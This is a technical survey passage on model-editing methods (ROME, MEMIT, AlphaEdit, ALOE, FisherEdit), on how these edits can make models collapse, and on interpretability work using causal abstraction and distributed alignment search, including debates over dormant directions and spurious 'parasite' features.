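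Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, success on edited prompts fell to 48–49%, about chance level, in all four models they tested. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether this recovery was real. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 at 2,000 edits, possibly because these models arrange their layers differently.

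One explanation for collapse is that edits accumulate in the parts of a weight matrix that matter most. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general abilities are closely tied to the matrix's dominant singular directions, along which it has the strongest effect. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions as performance fell. Protecting the directions helped preserve these abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

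### Representation shattering

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) examined how an edit affects the activations of related entities. They created 2,048 artificial entities and arranged them in three different circular orders. In each order, eight relations link an entity to those one to four steps away in either direction, so changing one link contradicts several others. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these links. It recalled 94 to 99% of the facts in each order and correctly answered 79 to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen. In a plot of its activations, the entities formed a ring.

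The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct neighbour with an entity one to four places away. They gave ROME facts from a second circular order to preserve, and kept the third order for testing. They measured distortion by comparing D, the matrix of distances between every pair of entities' activations, before and after the edit:

R = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

These are the average results for the order that ROME was supposed to preserve:

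| Distance between old and new answer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Distortion, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

In the plots, the ring loses its shape as the distance grows, an effect the researchers call representation shattering. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered its accuracy, by about 22 points on average. Distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy among these edits (r² = 0.905).

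This doesn't prove that the broken ring causes the errors. A more distant answer probably also needs a larger weight change, which could damage the geometry and the answers independently. The small model is also an extreme case, since single ROME edits do far less harm in large language models. But Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false facts about the order of the months, such as "eight months after January is August". The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring of months broke up and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a broad test they used to measure reasoning.

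### Protection against generalisation in 2026

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate what an edit writes from when it acts. Each edit has a write direction uᵢ and a gate gᵢ, and the layer's output for an input state h becomes

Wh + g₁(h)u₁ + g₂(h)u₂ + ...

Each edit's gate is exactly zero unless h points close enough to the direction learned for that edit, so most edits add nothing to most inputs. ALOE learns these directions from paraphrases, unrelated prompts, and questions about other properties of the same subject. It includes those questions because edits tend to spread to everything about their subject.

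The researchers compared ALOE with five older editors on three models, using 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,266 from a dataset called KnowEdit and 1,301 from zsRE. They required exact matches, which is stricter than comparing two probabilities. On the two Llama models, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all efficacy (success on the edited request) on CounterFact. On Qwen3-8B, ROME produced at least 98% of the new answers and generalised to 57–90% of rephrased prompts, but its locality was 0.20 or lower. AlphaEdit was the strongest older editor. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it generalised to 80–90% of rephrased prompts, with locality between 0.33 and 0.58.

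ALOE's efficacy was between 0.955 and 0.999 in every combination of model and dataset, and its locality was at least 0.981. But its edits generalised to only 0.217 to 0.472 of rephrased prompts. In a sample of 256 edits, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings did not activate the edit. A developer who used ALOE to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris could be fairly confident that the rest of the model was unaffected, but users who worded the question differently would often still be told that it is in Seattle.

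Yang and colleagues' FisherEdit is designed to protect the model without blocking whole directions. It uses 1,000 MMLU questions to estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, then penalises changes to sensitive weights more heavily. After about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 99.9% on edited prompts, 90.9% on paraphrases and 75.7% on neighbours, slightly better than AlphaEdit on all three. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) rose 2.6%, from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, a smaller increase than AlphaEdit's.

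These scores can't be compared with ALOE's because they come from comparing probabilities. AlphaEdit's neighbour score on CounterFact was 73% in the FisherEdit study, but its locality was 0.325 in the ALOE study, which used a closely related Llama model.

Protecting neighbouring facts conflicts with generalising to paraphrases because a rank-one edit affects both in the same way, through keys that overlap with the edited one. Restricting the edit to closer matches protects the neighbours but may exclude the paraphrases. AlphaEdit still did well on both on Llama-2-7B, generalising to 89% of rephrased zsRE questions with perfect locality. An editor that better distinguished paraphrases from neighbours could improve both scores, but no editor in the ALOE comparison did well on both across all three models.

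### Checking an edited model

Someone judging an edited model needs a separate test for each kind of failure:

| Possible failure | How to check |
|---|---|
| Later edits have overwritten earlier ones | After the last edit, ask again about every edited fact |
| The edit works in only one wording | Have the model write full answers to new rephrasings |
| The edit has spread too far | Compare answers with the original model's, for similar subjects and for other properties of the same subject |
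| General abilities have declined | Measure perplexity on ordinary text and run tests of knowledge, reasoning and refusals |
| The model no longer writes coherently | Read samples of its text |

Tests of an edit can easily leave out questions about the edited subject's other properties. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 73.3% on CounterFact's neighbour prompts but only 42.3% on such questions from RippleEdits.

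Probability scores can look normal when an edited model's text does not, so it is important to read the text too. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published scores on edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbours, but the edited models often wrote incoherently. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

Repeating the tests as edits accumulate is also worthwhile, because a model can seem stable for thousands of edits and then deteriorate quickly. In the same study, Llama3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also declined sharply at about the same point. Monitoring the size of the edited weights takes little compute, so it can be done between full tests. When Liu and colleagues ran a version of MEMIT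 that penalises changes to earlier edits, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's accuracy collapsed.

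## Finding the part of a state that carries a concept

Causal tracing restores an entire activation, but to change only the Space Needle's city, researchers have to know which part of the activation carries the city. They look for such parts with distributed alignment search (DAS) and judge the results by a standard called causal abstraction.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction compares a network with a high-level causal model, which is a small program with a variable for each concept and a rule for computing each variable from the others. For each variable, an alignment specifies a part of the network's state and a function, τ, that translates that part's values into values of the variable. The part need not be a set of neurons. *Parasite Features* (2026) uses the term "alignment map" for a learned, reversible function that turns a state into new coordinates, some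 of which may correspond to variables.

Let L be the network and H the causal model. Geiger and colleagues define H as an abstraction of L under a given alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets part I of the network's state to a value i,

τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x)

To compute the left side, we change the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the input and the change first, then run the causal model.

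Nobody can test every possible value of a state, and most values would never occur in practice. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which insert only values that the network computes for some real input. They can do the same in a causal model by running it on one input, the base, while giving one variable the value it has on another input, the source.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a task that is small enough to work through by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. One causal model for this task first computes an intermediate variable, M = A and B, and then outputs "M or C". Suppose an intervention takes M from the source:

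| Run of the causal model | A | B | C | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | true | true | false | true | true |
| Source input | false | true | true | false | true |
| Base input with M from the source | true | true | false | false | **false** |

The predicted output is "false", although the correct answer for both inputs is "true". If a researcher swaps part of the network's state in the same way and the network also answers "false", this supports the hypothesis that the swapped part carries M.

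The formula "(A or C) and (B or C)" gives the same output as the other algorithm for all eight possible inputs. But its intermediate variable "A or C" is true for both the base and the source, so swapping it should leave the answer at "true". Interventions can therefore distinguish two algorithms that ordinary test questions can't.

Large networks rarely match a causal model perfectly, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

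IIA = swaps after which the network gives the causal model's output / all swaps tested

An IIA of 50% may be no better than chance when there are only two possible answers.

### Why single neurons are not enough

Earlier methods assigned each variable its own group of neurons. This can fail even in a network that makes no errors, such as the two-neuron example from Geiger and colleagues. That network computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false:

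h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, the states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing x₁ in the causal model with its source value makes both inputs true, so the network should output "true". Replacing h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, and replacing h₂ gives an even lower total. The network outputs "false" in both cases.

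The direction r = (0.94, 0.34) does carry x₁, because r · h = x₁ for every input. This dot product is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Adding r to the base state raises it to 1 and gives the new state (0.60, 1.28). The coordinates now sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

### How distributed alignment search works

DAS learns such directions by gradient descent. A researcher writes a causal model, chooses a layer and token position, and sets k, the number of dimensions for the variable. Each training step then has five parts:

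1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save their states, b and s.
2. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the coordinate axes without stretching the space.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back, insert it into the base run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the causal model's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference (the cross-entropy loss).

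The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in methods that train the network itself to match a causal model. If R contains only the k rows of the rotation matrix that matter for the variable, steps 2 to 4 reduce to

new state = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

In the two-neuron example, R is the single row r. If k equals the full size of the state, the formula returns s, so the intervention is the same as whole-state patching. With several variables, each gets its own set of rows, perpendicular to the rows for the other variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a formal account that first transforms the network's variables with a reversible map, then applies the ordinary definition of abstraction to the new variables.

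Training a linear classifier to read the concept from each state is simpler, but the classifier can find information that the network doesn't use. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a software library for interventions, includes a test on sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier read the pronoun's gender with 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but swapping a one-dimensional DAS subspace changed the pronoun as intended at far fewer layers and positions.

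### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. People might solve this by checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results. Using a causal model that follows the same steps, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the network's first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%.

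Another causal model solves the task by storing the first object's identity and leaving all the comparisons to the final step. Its IIA in the first layer was at most 52%, about chance. The researchers then searched the "left pair matches" subspace for a smaller part that carried the first object's identity, and again found nothing above chance. The network had apparently kept information about whether the objects matched but discarded their identities. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

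The second experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. A causal model with one variable for the relation between the words and another for negation reached 100% IIA in layer 9. But this time the researchers could divide the subspace for the relation into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a stored relation, which the 100% IIA alone had not shown.

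When DAS was applied to untrained networks with random weights, IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find directions that control the output even if the network has not learned the concept.

### A price comparison in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to set k in advance, which is a problem for large models. A state in Alpaca-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and trying every k would take thousands of searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

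mᵢ = σ((i − start)/β) × σ((end − i)/β)

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and "start" and "end" are the learned boundaries of the subspace. The new value of coordinate i is mᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base's. At first β is large, so many coordinates are mixtures and gradient descent can move the boundaries gradually. As β shrinks towards zero, each mᵢ approaches 0 or 1.

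The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. It was correct 85% of the time. They compared four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

| What the causal model stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
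| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two causal models that check the price against a limit did much better. Their IIA was slightly higher than Alpaca's accuracy, because a swap sometimes corrects an error. When the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the state's dimensions.

These subspaces also worked on new inputs. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment for the lower limit on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it on a range from $2.51 to $5.51 without further training. IIA was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one. For the causal model with both limits, IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". It was still 0.71 on examples that Alpaca got wrong,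 so the model may compute the comparisons in much the same way even when its answer is wrong.

Transfer tests like these can expose subspaces that DAS has found by chance. In a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% achieved by always giving the most common answer. The IIA of this alignment fell to 0% in every transfer test.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

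Editing a subspace might change several other concepts along with the intended one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to detect this. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with several attributes. For example, a researcher copies the values in the "continent" subspace from a sentence about Tokyo into prompts about Paris. The model should then say that Paris is in Asia, but still say that people in Paris speak French.

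The benchmark has two basic measures. Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and Iso is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues added a loss for each attribute that should stay the same. They call this version multi-task DAS, or MDAS. These are the overall scores for Llama2-7B, in per cent:

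| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| An MDAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS was the best method, but the scores look better than they are because a swap with no effect would still score about 50%, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of about 100%. On new entities, even MDAS scored only ten points above that.

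Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Researchers could change the language without changing the continent, but country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the intervention. RAVEL penalises a swap that changes a city's language along with its country, whereas RippleEdits penalises an edit that changes the country but not the language. Someone who wants a model to infer the consequences of a new fact may not want perfectly isolated attributes.

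### Comparisons on a wider set of tasks

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on more models and tasks. One hypothesis was that a model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the correct option and then the letter at that position. Another was that it adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should make the model answer 32 instead of 42, because the source has nothing to carry.

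The table gives the IIA for three cases, in per cent. The first figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer:

| Method | Position of the answer, science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Position of the answer, questions about colours, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
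| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole state | 47 (72) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that uses the causal model to construct its features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, which is another reason to doubt that autoencoder features are the natural units of a model's computation.

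None of the methods found convincing evidence of a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have one, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved scores in a competition based on the benchmark.

Later work on the same Llama model makes it more plausible that the carry was the wrong hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS to study questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month achieved an IIA of nearly 100%. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while a subspace for the answer reached 100%. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The model represents the sum as several patterns that repeat with periods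 such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 neurons in this layer do much of the computation.

The subspaces also transferred between tasks. Swapping the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Swaps in the other direction usually produced the expected number, although the answer was sometimes 100 too high. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", swapping the state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

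### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a causal model is slightly wrong about every input, or that it is right about some kinds of input and wrong about others. Li and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases. They take inputs that the network answers correctly and connect two of them if swaps in both directions give the output the causal model predicts. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to recognise new inputs that belong in that group.

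The initial causal model for the "(A and B) or C" task had no intermediate variable, by design. DAS aligned the output with a state in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. In the largest well-explained group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the output equalled C and a state that carried only C could pass the test. This revealed "A and B" as the missing variable. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated A from B, and the results supported "(A and B) or C" over a logically equivalent formula.

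The method also worked on a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten people doing similar things, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model found the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were connected, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last one. On new inputs that a classifier assigned to the well-explained group, IIA was 98%.

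The results for RAVEL are less encouraging. In Llama-3.1-8B, an MDAS subspace for a city's language had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Li and colleagues found two well-explained groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. They conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages but does not carry language in general. Even this may overstate what the subspace does, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass. MDAS could favour a subspace with little effect because it rewards leaving other attributes unchanged.

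### Learning a subspace without labelled counterfactuals

To train DAS, researchers need the correct output for every swap, so they usually have to write a program that solves the task. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) describe a method that needs only a list of the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and takes the rest of the information from the network's own probabilities.

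Suppose the options in the base question have the letters X, C, P and A, and those in the source question have K, B, Q and D. The researcher lists each set of letters in order and specifies that a swap should transfer the position of the answer. If the model gives D a probability of 0.70 on the source question and the other three letters 0.05 each, dividing by their total of 0.85 gives a target of 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.82 for the four positions. Training adjusts the subspace so that, after the swap, the model divides its probability between X, C, P and A in the same proportions and therefore answers "A". The researcher doesn't need to specify which option is correct and can pair the questions at random.

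On MIB's multiple-choice and addition tasks, the method matched or beat the published DAS scores at the best layer in all but two comparisons, where it was about a point behind. But it used more data and training than DAS, and the two methods performed equally well when these were matched. The method's main advantage is therefore that the researcher has to provide little.

Training on the model's own answers also helps when those answers are wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions, of which Gemma-2 2B answered about 80% correctly. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers. Transferring the error is the right result for someone studying the model, because the state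 that produced the wrong answer should produce it again.

The method depends on a suitable list of answers. For the carry in addition, the list contains the sum with and without the carry, so writing the list already requires solving the problem. On RAVEL, where the model spreads its probability over many possible answers, the method did worse than DAS. As with DAS, a swap may change the output through a mechanism unrelated to the intended concept.

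Muratore and Mathis also trained a small function to change the subspace directly, without a source input. The researcher requests an answer, and the function computes the edit from the difference between the requested and current probabilities. In Gemma-2 2B, this produced the requested multiple-choice answer 94.8% of the time. The same kind of function added to a fixed DAS subspace succeeded 81.7% of the time, so a subspace that works well for swaps is not necessarily the best for control. The function produced the requested carry only 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

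### Using the same edit to adapt a model

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, had already turned the DAS formula into a way of adapting a model to new tasks. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces the source's coordinates, Rs, with values computed from the current state h:

new state = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and the vector c so that the model produces the desired outputs, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The edit applies at chosen layers, to a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt. For a 4,096-dimensional state and a four-dimensional subspace, each edit has 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 32,772 adjustable numbers.

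LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard method that trains low-rank changes to a model's weights. It still performed best among such lightweight methods on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, though not on arithmetic.

Unlike DAS, LoReFT does not use a causal model. Its training data specifies which outputs are correct but not which variable the subspace should carry, so a successful edit may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. LoReFT is still useful for control. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats the four-dimensional version as a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

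## Checking that the network really uses the concept that was found

A network can have high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even if it doesn't rely on the swapped part of its state when nobody intervenes. Since 2023, researchers have described several ways a swap can succeed without revealing how the network normally works, and they disagree about how much this matters.

### Dormant pathways

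Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three neurons and returns its input x unchanged:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. The output ignores h₁. A change in h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is zero for every input. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

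| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base patched along (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its dot product is 1/√2 with the base state and 5/√2 with the source state. Adding the difference, 4/√2, times v to the base state raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The output therefore rises by 4, the same as when h₃ is copied.

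Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone would not change the output. Swapping along the combination does, because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Distributed alignment search (DAS) evaluates a direction by its effect on the output, so it cannot distinguish v from h₃.

Real MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the last matrix of an MLP layer compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations. Researchers can therefore test a direction by splitting it into the part that the matrix ignores and the part that it uses, then patching along the second part only. If most of the effect disappears, the effect depended on differences that never reach the rest of the network.

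Makelov and colleagues applied this test to sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

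| What the researchers swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of the direction that later components use | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect in the test, and swapping the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. For the residual-stream test, the researchers counted only the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads use, because the later layers together use every direction in the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream because all earlier updates at a position must pass through it.

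Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL are nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that does not change the layer's output, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that the test would also reject h₃, the one direction that everyone accepts as genuine. The toy network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so only the component along (0, 2, 1) affects it. The vector for h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which lies along that direction, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect. Patching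 with the first part alone produces 20% of the original effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The same calculation for v gives 40%, so the supposed illusion scores higher than the genuine direction. These figures use the shortened vectors without rescaling. If we rescale each one to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both recover the full effect, because this network has only one output. Either way, the test cannot identify the genuine direction in the toy network. It is more informative in a real MLP layer, where rescaling does not automatically restore the effect because there are hundreds of outputs.

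Wu and colleagues also argue that the normal variation in a network's states can include dimensions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may extend into those dimensions. They consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. If someone established a strong case, Wu and colleagues would regard it as a discovery about causal structure latent in the network.

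Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can make v the genuine direction. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the original direction having revealed something the layer had learned.

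The disagreement is partly about what a successful swap shows. The direction v can be used to control the output, but h₂ never changes on ordinary inputs, so v does not explain how the network normally computes its output.

### When the alignment map does the work

DAS only rotates a state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without further restrictions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

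- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The order in which the network computes its neurons can match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The result holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own state, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and put each one in a separate coordinate. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's new answer and return a state that produces it. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm, an IIA of 100% gives almost no information about the network.

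Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could learn such maps in practice. They used the task from the first DAS experiments, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, IIA for the causal models that check whether pairs match fell substantially in the third layer. Researchers would normally take such a drop as a clue to where the network holds a variable. When the map was a reversible neural network, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights. IIA for the causal model that stores the first object's identity stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to their non-linear map being too small.

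They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences about two people, like the ones about Mary and John. Their causal model had one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps achieved a perfect IIA on models with random weights at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps could also align the causal model, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

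The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments partly address this, because Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on examples they had not used for training. These examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so the maps might still fail a harder transfer test. The alignment that Boundless DAS found in a LLaMA model with random weights did fail such tests.

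If researchers allow only rotations, the theorem doesn't apply, but they may miss concepts that a network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who train classifiers to read concepts from activations have long faced the same choice between simple and powerful classifiers, and have not agreed on which to use.

The complexity of the map can still be informative. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA before, at and after this point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. The success of a simple map is therefore better evidence of what the network has learned than the success of a complex one, although there is no agreed limit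 on how complex a map can be.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also find concepts that a network does not use. The paper begins with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural: "the man next to the counter is", but "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model should not contain a variable that works like this.

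Suppose we add a neuron to such a model whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. The model already has a direction that affects whether the verb is singular or plural. A direction halfway between that one and the new neuron now seems to represent the false rule, because copying its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man pushes the verb towards the plural.

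This resembles the dormant pathway, except that the model may use both parts. The model uses the direction to choose the verb's number in ordinary sentences, and a real model also uses gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". The feature is parasitic because the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

The paper proves that a linear map can create such a link under fairly general conditions. The map requires one direction that separates the two classes of input and another that steers the output. Copying a value from one class to the other causes a large change along the separating direction, which the map can turn into a change along the steering direction that is large enough to alter the output. Copying within a class must cause only a small change, so that the output stays the same. The two directions can be perpendicular and can belong to unrelated concepts. A similar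 result holds for the rotations used in DAS, but under stricter conditions.

To test this in practice, the researchers applied a rotation, then a linear transformation of just two coordinates, and swapped the first of those two. In Pythia-1B, swapping it between sentences about men and sentences about women strongly shifted the balance between singular and plural verbs, as the false rule predicts. Swaps that used only the rotation had a weaker effect.

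The second test used the carry in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but DAS had failed to find the carry convincingly in the model. With the more flexible map, swaps often changed the answer by ten, as swapping a real carry variable would.

The researchers then examined the two coordinates in the layer where each map worked best by moving prompts to points throughout the plane and recording how the output changed. For both the false rule and the carry, one diagonal separated the two classes of input, while the output changed along the other. In ordinary sentences, the prompts varied in a direction that had little effect on the relevant output. For genuine agreement between a subject and its verb, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

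Removing the two dimensions found for the carry only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the model does not need the supposed carry variable. The direction that detects a carry could also be linked to changes in the answer other than ten, which would make no sense if the direction were part of a real carrying procedure.

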